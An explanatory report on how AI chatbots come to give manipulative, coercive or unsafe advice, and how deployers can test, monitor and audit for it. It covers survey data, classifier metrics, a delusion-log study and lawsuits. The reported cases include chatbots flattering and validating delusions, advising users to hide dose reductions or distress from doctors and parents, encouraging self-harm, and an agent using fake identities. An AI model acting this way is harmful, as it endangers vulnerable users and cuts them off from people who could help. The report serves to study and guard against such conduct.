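# Manipulative, coercive and unsafe advice from AI chatbots: how it arises and how to monitor for it

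## What counts as manipulative, coercive or unsafe advice, and where it can be caught

An AI chatbot answers a person's messages with text from a large language model, a statistical model that a developer trains on an enormous amount of writing to predict what comes next. Companies sell chatbots as general assistants (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini), as coaches for health, money or study, and as companion apps for friendship, romance or emotional support. The company that offers a chatbot to users is its deployer. Many deployers rent the model from another firm and add their own instructions and filters.

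Harmful conduct here means manipulation, coercion or unsafe advice in a chatbot's replies. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 users whose messages showed delusional thinking and who, by their own or their families' account, had been psychologically harmed by using a chatbot. The chatbots often encouraged the delusions or helped to build them, and in a small number of cases they encouraged self-harm.

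### How many people ask chatbots for support

Surveys differ on how many people are exposed, mostly because their questions differ. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, a breakdown of the same survey, reports that share as 20% among people aged 18 to 29 and 2% among those 65 and over. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found a higher figure, with 16% of adults using AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, but that includes people who only looked up symptoms. The share who talked through personal concerns, as they might with a companion, was 9%, close to Pew's one in ten. Of those who used AI for mental health, 42% followed up with a professional,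 so for the majority no clinician had an obvious chance to correct a bad answer.

Younger groups report more use. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) describes a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, of whom 34% had used a chatbot for mental health support at least once and 27% within the past month. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) draws on a November 2025 survey in which nearly one in five people aged 12 to 21 had sought mental health advice from a chatbot. British figures look lower. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (November 2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 64% of adults had used a chatbot in the past six months. Of those users, 8% had wanted mental health or wellbeing support, or about 5% of all adults surveyed, and a quarter had looked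 up medical advice.

### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and unsafe advice

In an invented example, a 52-year-old woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure tells a health-coaching chatbot that she is tired and wants to skip tomorrow's walk. The chatbot replies that regular walking tends to lower blood pressure, that one missed day will matter little, and that ten minutes round the block would still count. This is persuasion by reasons, which *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines as output likely to shape, reinforce or change what people do, believe or prefer by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The woman can check each claim, and she faces no penalty if she skips the walk.

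Suppose instead the chatbot replies that it has been looking forward to the walk all day, that it would hate to see her give up on the two of them, and that people who skip once nearly always quit. El-Sayed and colleagues describe manipulative output as also likely to shape behaviour or belief, but by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, and as likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. The reply fits this description because the chatbot falsely claims to have looked forward to the walk, makes an unsupported claim about people who skip, and uses guilt where it should give reasons.

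Coercion puts a price on refusal. Here the chatbot replies that unless she logs the walk by noon it will report her to her employer's wellness scheme and she will lose her insurance discount. In 2024 El-Sayed and colleagues regarded the coercive capabilities of AI as largely hypothetical. A threat of bodily force is indeed beyond a chatbot. A lost discount is within its reach if the deployer has connected it to the woman's account, and even an empty threat puts pressure on someone who believes it. (An empty threat is also a deception, so a reviewer who meets one should record both manipulation and coercion.)

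Now the woman writes that her chest has felt tight since she climbed the stairs, and asks whether she should see someone. The chatbot kindly replies that it is most likely a strained muscle and that she should rest and see how it feels next week. This advice is unsafe because following it would foreseeably put her at risk, even though the reply is gentle and involves no trickery or pressure.

Manipulation and coercion describe how an influence works, while unsafe advice describes what it leads to. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, similarly distinguish process harm, the damage that manipulation does to a person's reasoning whether or not it succeeds, from outcome harm, which depends on what the person then believes or does. One reply can cause both. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, gives the example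 of a model that uses fear to push someone into an ill-informed decision that damages their health. Honest reasons can also lead to harm. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a parent accepts a sound case for a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Akbulut and colleagues point out that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A deployer that used this legal test as its whole definition would probably ignore the guilt-laden reply about the walk.

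Researchers disagree on whether manipulation has to be hidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says experts commonly use the term for influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses it more loosely, saying that manipulation often operates covertly, or uses emotional and cognitive weak points to get round careful thought. The looser reading seems better for chatbots. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body, and the client may know perfectly well what the coach is doing. (They use the case to concede that reasons and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since one conversation can contain both.) Covertness is also a poor test for anyone working from a written log, which doesn't show what the user realised. Asking users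 afterwards may not settle it either, because the question itself can predispose people to answer yes, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023).

### Why intent is not needed

People usually understand manipulation as intentional, and some research definitions keep that condition; the one that Akbulut and colleagues use includes the word "deliberately". The definition of manipulative output from El-Sayed and colleagues drops it and depends only on the text's likely effect. This is more workable for a deployed chatbot, because a model can produce manipulative text without any plan to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways this can happen, one of which is imitation. Models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of guilt-tripping, flattery and pressure, and they can reproduce these tactics when a conversation resembles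 the situations in which people use them.

The other route is human feedback, which in chatbots mainly takes the form of preference training. After a model has learned to predict text, it generates two or more replies to the same message. People mark the reply they prefer, or a second model, trained on earlier ratings, estimates which one they would prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot's model to make high-scoring replies more likely, and repeats this over many messages. The scores reflect what raters liked at the time of rating. If a flattering or guilt-inducing reply scores higher than a plain one, training makes similar replies more likely, even though nobody asked for them. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, can arise this way.

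Carroll and colleagues say that training creates an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the system's reward. The system may still not learn the behaviour if training is too short or there is too little data. The period over which the developer optimises also matters. A system trained to maximise approval of a single reply has less room for manipulation than one trained to maximise use over months, because people do not become dependent on a product in one message.

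Carroll and colleagues reserve "intent" for a process of reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective. Establishing that would often require access to the model's internal workings, and there is no agreed method for it. A reviewer with a chat log therefore cannot settle whether the model had intent, but does not need to, because the chatbot makes the woman with the blood pressure tablets feel just as guilty either way. The absence of a plan in the model does not excuse the company either. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of what they build.

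### Who brings the danger into the conversation

A chatbot can start the harmful conduct itself. The woman asks for a breakfast idea, and the coach adds that her tablets are probably making her tired and she might try doing without them. A chatbot can also amplify a harmful idea the user brings. She writes that she suspects the tablets are poisoning her, and the coach agrees, saying she knows her body better than any doctor. Or it can fail to respond to a danger sign. She asks for a shopping list and mentions that she sees little point in being around next month, and the coach supplies the list but ignores the remark.

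Every word of the reply in that last exchange is harmless. A program that reads only the chatbot's side of the conversation will find nothing wrong, because the fault is visible only when the reply is read with the user's message. Testers can also miss problems if they don't supply the right messages. A tester who plays a cheerful, neutral user will see only what the chatbot starts unprompted. To see amplification, the tester has to express a false belief and persist with it, and to see a failure to respond, the tester has to include the sign that the chatbot should respond to.

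In real conversations, it is often hard to tell whether the chatbot started a problem or amplified it. Moore and colleagues describe delusions that user and chatbot built together over thousands of messages. Markers of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. Logged conversations are stronger evidence than recollection, but the 19 users entered the study because something had gone wrong. The percentages therefore describe conversations of this kind and don't estimate how common they are.

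### The path of one message

Before the model receives the message about the tight chest, the deployer's software assembles one long text. The system prompt comes first. It contains the deployer's standing instructions, which the user normally never sees. For this coach it might read "be upbeat, keep users active, avoid alarming them". Notes saved from earlier sessions come next, perhaps that the woman worries about her health and likes reassurance. The earlier turns of the conversation follow, as far as they fit. If the conversation is very long, the software may cut or summarise the oldest turns, and her mention of blood pressure tablets may be lost. Her new message comes last. The model works from this text alone, and each of these harmless-looking parts has already tilted the answer towards "rest and see".

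The system prompt is especially worth checking as a source of manipulation. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues used the system prompt to give Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and, in one condition, also told it to use specific manipulative cues. King reports that the models were most manipulative under explicit instruction, but cautions that behaviour in this controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The finding is still a reason to doubt a deployer who relies on the model developer's safety tests, since those tests probably ran without the deployer's system prompt.

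The model then generates a reply, usually with some randomness, so the same message can get a good answer in one run and a bad one in the next. An output filter may check the reply and block it, replace it or add a helpline number. Some deployers also filter the incoming message. The app displays the result alongside things the model didn't write, such as a streak counter, an evening notification that the coach misses her, and a cancel button three screens down. These additions can be manipulative even when the reply is not. Finally, the deployer stores a log. If the log omits the system prompt, the memory notes or the filter's action, nobody can later work out why the reply came out as it did.

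Four kinds of control can act along this path. A test runs invented conversations through the system, usually before release. A monitor examines real conversations. A guardrail changes, blocks or redirects what the chatbot does. An audit is a structured examination against stated criteria, usually done by someone outside the company.

| Stage | Test | Monitor or guardrail | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
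| System prompt | Run the same conversations with and without it | Alert staff when someone changes it | Read every version |
| Memory | Plant a misleading note and compare replies | Keep certain kinds of note out | Inspect what the app saves |
| Earlier turns | Run long conversations as well as short ones | Score the whole conversation | Check how the software cuts old turns |
| Model | Repeat each conversation many times | Send risky topics to a more cautious model | Request results for each model version |
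| Output filter | Feed it replies with known faults | Block or replace a reply | Measure what it misses |
| App | Try to leave, cancel or complain | Limit notifications and show sources of help | Examine screens and notifications |
| Stored log | Confirm that it records the earlier stages | Search for harmful conduct and users at risk | Draw a random sample |

These controls differ in timing more than the table shows. A filter has a moment or two to judge one reply before the woman reads it. A monitor that works on stored logs can assess the whole conversation, but only after she has received the reply.

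### How to read a classifier's results

Filters and monitors usually depend on a classifier, a program that assigns text to a category such as "suicide risk", usually with a score. As a made-up example, suppose a classifier is run on 10,000 conversations, of which 100 actually show suicide risk.

| | Risk present | No risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
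| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of conversations in which the risk occurs, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are true cases, here 80 of 278, or about 29%. Roughly seven flags in ten are false, even with a false positive rate of 2%, because harmless conversations far outnumber true cases.

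Whoever runs the classifier also has to choose the score at which it raises a flag. Moore and colleagues had a language model rate from 0 to 10 how well each message matched a description, such as encouragement of self-harm. For most descriptions they counted a score of seven or above as a match. For those concerning harm they required nine, to maximize precision, and accepted that they would miss more true cases. That suits researchers who want to be sure of what they report. A deployer trying to reach people in danger would probably want a lower cutoff, and would need staff to read the extra false alarms.

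All these measures depend on knowing which cases are true, and in practice human readers decide that. When Moore and colleagues compared the model's labels with their own on a sample of 560, agreement was 0.566, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.613. A company that quotes a sensitivity of 80% should therefore be able to say who labelled the true cases and how often those people agreed with one another.

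## Reading the record of harmful cases

Most of the detailed public accounts of harm from chatbots come from lawsuits. A suit opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiff's lawyers give their client's version of events and quote the chat messages that support it. The company's lawyers then file an answer, in which they also quote selectively. When deciding whether to let a suit proceed, a US court generally assumes the plaintiff's account is true and considers only whether it would amount to a legal wrong, so a decision to let the suit proceed doesn't establish what happened. Readers therefore need to keep track of who made each claim and what evidence they had for it.

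### The claims in the Wan case

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had lived with epilepsy since she was 14. She died in February 2026, and her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October. Amazon had told her in November 2025 that it would lay her off, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026), and she worried that her epilepsy drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her chances of another job. In January she asked ChatGPT about taking less of the drug. Her parents allege that the chatbot, then running GPT-4o, drew up a day-by-day schedule that took her from her full dose to nothing in about 25 days.

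The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT, so this case has better evidence than most. But some claims in the reports by Mint, City News Service (*Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*) and IBTimes UK (*OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*) are much better supported than others.

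| Claim | Who makes it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT repeatedly supported the reduction | The New York Times, from the messages | Independent reading of the log |
| Wan voiced concern about it at least 158 times | The New York Times, from the messages | Independent count |
| ChatGPT advised her not to tell her doctors | The parents | Allegation |
| She died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy | The medical examiner, as the parents report | Official finding, at second hand |
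| Newer models better recognise when someone needs urgent help | OpenAI | Company's own claim |
| The chatbot's advice caused her death | The parents | Allegation |

The count of 158 is probably the most useful item for someone designing a monitor. Reporters with no claim for damages compiled it from the user's own words, and it shows how many chances there were to intervene. It doesn't show how the chatbot answered each time, although Mint quotes one reply, that she was "absolutely not to worry".

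The cause of death is harder to establish. According to the complaint, a post-mortem test found the drug at about a fifth of the minimum therapeutic level. That supports the parents' case, but sudden death in epilepsy also happens to people who take their medication. Wan's neurologist told the Times that he would not have considered taking her off the drug. His expert opinion supports the claim that the advice was bad more than it helps establish what killed her.

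OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. The company removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February, a day after Wan is thought to have died. Its remark about newer models may well be true, but it is not a response to any allegation about the old one. OpenAI had not answered in court when IBTimes UK reported on the suit, and City News Service notes that no court has ruled on the allegations.

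### What the Character.AI settlement leaves open

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion app whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had rehired the app's founders and licensed some of its technology. Nolan's (2026) *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* both state as fact that Setzer had sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, but they report as an allegation that the chatbot encouraged him to kill himself. Later retellings often omit this distinction.

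In January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle this suit and several others. The filings contain no admission of liability, and the terms are undisclosed. JURIST reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case because of the agreement and gave the parties 90 days to finalise it or reopen the case. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for companies that face such suits, describes the case as settled before the court reached the merits, so no court has decided what the chatbot did to Setzer.

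The companies' replies add few facts. Character.AI had argued that the US Constitution protects chatbot output as speech, and the judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. A company may make such a change because it believes the product was dangerous or because it wants fewer lawsuits. Nolan points out that the change may protect Character.AI from further legal action.

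Even accounts of legal rulings can conflict. Mondaq reports that the judge let the design claims go ahead but left open whether the chatbot was legally a "product". National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that she decided it was one, at least for claims about specific design features. Anyone relying on this point would need to check the ruling itself.

### Raine and Gordon

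Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes their claim that ChatGPT began as a homework aid, became his confidant, drew him away from his family and eventually helped him plan his death. The complaint quotes an exchange in which Adam wanted his family to find a sign of what he was planning and stop him, and ChatGPT asked him to keep it out of sight and to let their conversation be the first place where someone saw him.

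OpenAI responded more fully to this case than to the others. In a court filing reported by Insurance Journal (2025), its lawyers say that ChatGPT directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. They also say that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. The family's lawyer called the filing disturbing and accused the company of blaming everyone else, including Adam.

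The two sides' numbers are compatible. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the family's count, in which ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times. Some of those 1,275 mentions could be the referrals that OpenAI cites, since a message that offers a crisis line usually names the problem. A hundred good referrals could also appear in the same log as the exchange about hiding the sign. To judge the chatbot's conduct, a reader would need to see what it wrote straight after each referral, which neither total shows.

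According to Business Today's *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's suicide, say ChatGPT became his 'suicide coach'* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the published chat logs were authentic but said they lacked the "full context". OpenAI also conceded that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This admission deserves more weight than the company's general assurances, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the family had quoted selectively, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. By December 2025 the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

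One San Francisco court now handles the Raine suit together with other cases. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the lawyers' motion to coordinate the cases and warns that the motion is a partisan account. On 1 December 2026, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated suits at 33. The increase does not reflect any new court finding, because coordination is a matter of court management and the order did not address the merits.

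Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old who lived in Colorado, died in November 2025. His mother's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and persuaded him that living was the wrong choice. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* quotes lines from the complaint in which the chatbot describes the end of existence as painless. It also reports the claim that ChatGPT rewrote his favourite childhood picture book as what the lawyers call a "suicide lullaby". OpenAI called the death "very tragic", said it was reviewing the filings and described its general work on distress, but did not give its own account of the chat log. The allegations remain unproven, and for now the public has only the quotations that his mother's lawyers chose.

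### The Connecticut murder-suicide

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate has sued OpenAI in California state court, and his has sued in federal court. Both estates allege that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoia and helped direct it at her.

Part of the log is public because Soelberg posted it himself. Legal Newsline's *Murderer's estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* quotes replies such as "Erik, you're not crazy. Your instincts are sharp". It also reports that when a printer blinked as he walked past, ChatGPT described it as a surveillance device. When his mother objected to his switching it off, she became the centre of the delusion.

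But Soelberg chose which chats to post, and those from the final days are missing. His estate's lawyers were still seeking those transcripts when they sued. Storyboard18's *US lawsuit links ChatGPT to fatal shooting, sparks debate on AI accountability* reports that OpenAI had released none of them, and quotes the company as calling the case deeply tragic and saying it was reviewing the lawsuit. NewsX's *Elon Musk Vs Sam Altman* reports that the posted chats contain no discussion of killing his mother. NewsX is a weak source, since it wrongly dates the killing to September, but if that detail about the chats is right, the public log supports the claim that ChatGPT fed his delusions much better than the claim that it encouraged violence.

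The federal judge, Richard Seeborg, drew a related distinction in April 2026 when he refused to dismiss the son's suit. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether the chatbot's conduct caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's. Both suits continue, the mother's among the coordinated cases. (OpenAI also faces 41 suits over the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, which, as Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports, it asked a judge to dismiss in November.)

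### The "Emma" case

Emma Doe, as court papers call her, is a 13-year-old plaintiff in North Carolina whose parents sued Google on 4 November 2026. Her school had blocked the standalone Gemini chatbot, but she reached the same model on her school laptop through AI Mode, a feature of Google Search, according to NDTV's *13-Year-Old Used School Laptop To Plan Suicide With Google Gemini, Lawsuit Claims* (2026). Her earliest recorded prompt was about Google's name and logo. By December 2025 she was writing about anxiety and depression. Her parents allege that Gemini told her she had severe psychological disorders, coached her to hide her distress and, in early 2026, helped her prepare for suicide. She did not attempt suicide.

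*'Should Terrify All of Us'*, by Wilkins, quotes a logged message from the complaint in which Emma asked the chatbot how to stop her "addiction of asking AI random questions". A system that checked only for talk of suicide would miss this plea for help with the chatbot itself.

Adults learned of this through the school's monitoring software. *Lawsuit Blames a School-Issued Chromebook for Student's Mental Health Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that the software notified a former counsellor, who told the parents. According to NDTV's account of the complaint, the software flagged a document titled "Funeral" but none of the chats, and the alert went to someone who had left the school nine months earlier.

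Google said it was reviewing the claims and that Search shows hotline information when a query suggests a crisis, according to Yildirim's *Lawsuit Claims Student's Google AI Use Turned Into 'Life-Threatening Obsession'*. The parents allege that Google's products never triggered a crisis alert. Both could be true if "alert" means a message to an adult, because a hotline box appears only on the child's screen. The complaint also cites tests by KORA, a research group, in which the Gemini model handled teenage mental health crises appropriately only 7% of the time. Those tests would be independent evidence about the model, but not about what it wrote to Emma. She survived, so she may be able to describe what she believed and why, which a log alone can't show.

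### Wellness assistants and agents

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, is an older case in which the fault was clear without a court ruling. The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, offered Tessa to the public and took it down in May 2023, just as the charity was closing its staffed helpline. An activist, Sharon Maxwell, had published screenshots in which Tessa gave her weight-loss advice. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, though it might be unremarkable in a diet app.

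Researchers had built Tessa with scripted replies and tested that version in a randomised trial. Cass, the company that ran the software, later said it had added generative AI in an upgrade, and the charity said nobody had told it about the change. The trial results therefore described an earlier version of the product. The fault came to light only when an outsider asked the chatbot a few pointed questions.

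The nearest recent parallel is a lawsuit from July 2026, although it concerns a general assistant rather than a dedicated coach. Business Standard reports that Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, accuses ChatGPT of giving him false advice about recurring dizziness and discouraging him from seeking medical attention. He says he suffered a life-threatening blood clot in the lung as a result. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is not a substitute for professional care. If Winters's account is accurate, the exchange resembles the invented coach's answer about a tight chest, where the danger came entirely from delaying care.

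An AI agent, a model that can act through tools such as email or web accounts, can put pressure on someone who never chose to talk to it. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, reported on an agent that used fake identities on a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept into a shared program. This was manipulation because the fake identities hid who was asking. The user's conversation with such an agent might contain only an ordinary instruction, so an investigator would need a record of everything the agent sent and did.

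### What recurs in the cases

Heavy use is the most visible common feature. According to the plaintiffs, Adam Raine was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT a month before he died, Wan was sending more than 1,500 messages a week, and Emma was exchanging thousands a month. It is unclear whether heavy use worsens distress or growing distress leads people to use chatbots more. Harm can also occur without a long history of heavy use. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his family's claim that he had no history of mental illness and used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years. They say his use changed in January 2026, when he began asking about Stoic philosophy, and that he died in April. A monitor that watched only established heavy users could have started watching him too late.

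Validation includes more than flattery. ChatGPT allegedly praised Wan for refusing a blood test and attributed her doctors' advice to "risk aversion". It told Soelberg his suspicions were sound. In Emma's case, the chatbot allegedly confirmed and deepened a frightened child's worst beliefs about herself, which a reviewer who looks only for praise would miss. The 19 users' chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, which did not come from lawyers, also show frequent agreement with harmful beliefs.

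In the Wan, Raine and Emma complaints, the chatbot advises the user to hide something from a doctor or parent. Soelberg's family also didn't know how much he relied on ChatGPT, but a user hiding something is different from a chatbot advising it. Advice to conceal is worth searching for directly because it shuts out the people best placed to notice an error. It will sometimes be legitimate, for instance when a teenager has reason to fear a violent parent.

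The warnings were not all missed for the same reason. According to the Raine complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, and the weekly number rose from two or three to more than 20 over about four months. If that is right, the systems detected the risk but the company failed to respond adequately. In Emma's case, the school's monitor allegedly failed to flag the chats. A better classifier might have helped Emma, but it would have done little for Adam unless someone acted on the flags.

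Some of this pattern reflects how lawyers select and present cases. The law firm Edelson represents both the Raine family and Suzanne Adams's estate. The Raine and Wan complaints also share the argument that OpenAI protected copyrighted text more strictly than its users' safety. Lawyers look for features that helped an earlier case, and a death without a long, damaging log may never reach a court. The pattern is therefore useful for deciding what a reviewer should look for, but it is poor evidence of what a typical harmful conversation looks like.

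### Why cases cannot settle frequency or cause

The 33 coordinated suits don't show that harm is vanishingly rare, even though ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Some harm never leads to a suit. Raine's parents found his chats when they searched his phone, and Soelberg's son came across his father's videos on social media. If nobody looks, or the user has deleted the conversation, there is no case. People who took bad advice and recovered seldom sue. A court may also decide that some of the 33 deaths and injuries had nothing to do with the chatbot. New plaintiffs don't necessarily bring new incidents either, as with the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026).

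It is hard to tell from chat logs whether a chatbot's replies caused a suicide. Suppose, for illustration, that ten million people use a chatbot regularly, and that 10 in every 100,000 people in a similar population die by suicide each year. About 1,000 users would then die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some of them would have discussed suicide with the chatbot, and some of those logs would contain terrible replies. Attributing a death to the replies requires working out what would have happened without them, which the logs don't record.

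OpenAI relies on this gap when it points to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. Those thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger anyway, but they also make him the kind of user whom a bad reply could hurt most, so they fit both sides' accounts. A jury may still decide, from testimony and medical records that the public has not seen, that the chatbot contributed to his death, but its verdict would not measure the risk to other users. Research on groups, by contrast, cannot show what caused one person's death. Business Standard describes two studies from 2026 that link agreeable or warmly phrased chatbots to worse judgement and more errors, and correctly adds that neither proves sycophancy caused Wan's death.

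In its February 2026 update, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement because early filings leave out many circumstances. That is a fair request about who or what caused a death, although it also benefits OpenAI as a defendant. It is much less persuasive about the chatbot's replies, because a reviewer can usually decide whether advice was unsafe from an authentic log with enough of the surrounding conversation. If ChatGPT did tell a woman with severe epilepsy to hide a dose reduction from her doctors, a deployer can treat that reply as a fault and test for it now, without waiting years for a court to decide why she died.

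## Writing a codebook of the conduct to look for

Two reviewers who mark whatever seems harmful to them in the same log will often mark different replies. A codebook is a written set of labels, called codes, with rules for when each one applies. Moore and colleagues used 28 codes in their Stanford-led study of delusional conversations. One is for a chatbot that claims a special bond with the user. It applies only when the chatbot explicitly compares itself with others, so it covers "I'm the only one who gets you" but not "You're my everything". Both lines might worry a reviewer, but the rule lets two people agree on whether this code applies, and another code can cover the second line.

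Each codebook entry lists whose messages it covers, what to include and exclude, and examples of both matches and near misses. The near misses are probably the most useful part, because they resolve disagreements that coders would otherwise have to settle message by message.

### Choosing what to label

Ten of the 28 codes describe the user's messages and 18 describe the chatbot's. Separate codes let a reviewer find every message in which a user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then count each type of reply the chatbot gave. A single label such as "suicide conversation" would cover both a user who received good help and one whose suicidal thoughts the chatbot encouraged.

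A label can apply to one message or to a whole conversation. Moore and colleagues labelled single messages, using the three messages before each one only to clarify its meaning. This works for conduct that fits in one message, such as a declaration of love, but works badly for pressure that builds over an hour or advice that is dangerous only because of something the user mentioned much earlier. Labels for whole conversations can capture these, but two coders may then agree on a label while thinking of different passages. Asking coders to quote the passage they based the label on reduces this problem.

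Tactics and harms need separate labels, such as "uses guilt" and "delays medical care", and a reply can have both. Coders can see a tactic in the text, but they usually can't tell whether harm occurred, because the log rarely records what the user did next. A harm label therefore has to be based on what the advice would probably lead to.

A label can be yes or no, or it can be graded by severity. Grades separate a slightly gushing compliment from a reply telling a user he is a prophet, and researchers at Anthropic have used a severity scale to rate how far conversations disempower users. But people who agree that something is present may still disagree about how bad it is. A sensible compromise is to decide yes or no first, then grade only the messages marked yes. The match scores that Moore and colleagues used are not severity grades, since a mild compliment could score 10 for positive affirmation.

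### How the researchers built and applied the 28 codes

Moore and colleagues collected logs between September 2025 and January 2026 through a survey and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. Journalists referred some participants after checking the real events behind their chats. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process, or showed no signs of delusion. The 19 remaining logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One user accounted for 31% of the messages, so the main percentages are averages across users, each counted equally.

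Five members of the team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and three logs in full, then drew up 53 draft codes. Over three rounds, they labelled messages by hand, compared their labels with a language model's, and rewrote the rules where the two differed. By the end, they had cut the list to 28 codes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then labelled every message, giving a short reason, an exact quotation and a match score for each code.

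To check the model, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, ten that the model had marked as matches and ten chosen at random. Three people labelled each message without seeing the model's answer, and the researchers compared that answer with the majority label.

| | Human majority: yes | Human majority: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 183 | 116 | 299 |
| Model: no | 8 | 253 | 261 |
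| Total | 191 | 369 | 560 |

The model and the human majority agreed on 436 of the 560 messages, or 77.9%. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. The model marked 53.4% of the messages yes and the humans marked 34.1% yes. If both had handed out their answers at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on yes for 18.2% of messages and on no for 30.7%, which makes 48.9% in all. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

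kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), or about 0.57, which matches the published 0.566. That figure is Cohen's kappa, which is for two coders. The 0.613 for agreement among the humans is Fleiss' kappa, a related formula for three or more, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

Kappa can mislead when nearly every answer is the same. For the code "dismisses counterevidence", all three people agreed that it did not apply to 16 of the 20 messages, and no message had a majority for yes. Yet kappa was −0.071, slightly worse than chance. The test therefore gives little evidence of whether people can recognise the behaviour when it occurs. Testing that requires more messages that are likely to show it, which is one reason for including messages that the model had already marked.

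That choice makes the sample unrepresentative of ordinary traffic. People confirmed 61% of the model's positive labels across all 560 messages, but only 39% (19 of 49) among the messages drawn at random. Deployers therefore need to know how the messages were sampled to interpret an accuracy figure.

### What the delusional conversations contained

The main results look different when set beside the checks for each code. The table combines the two.

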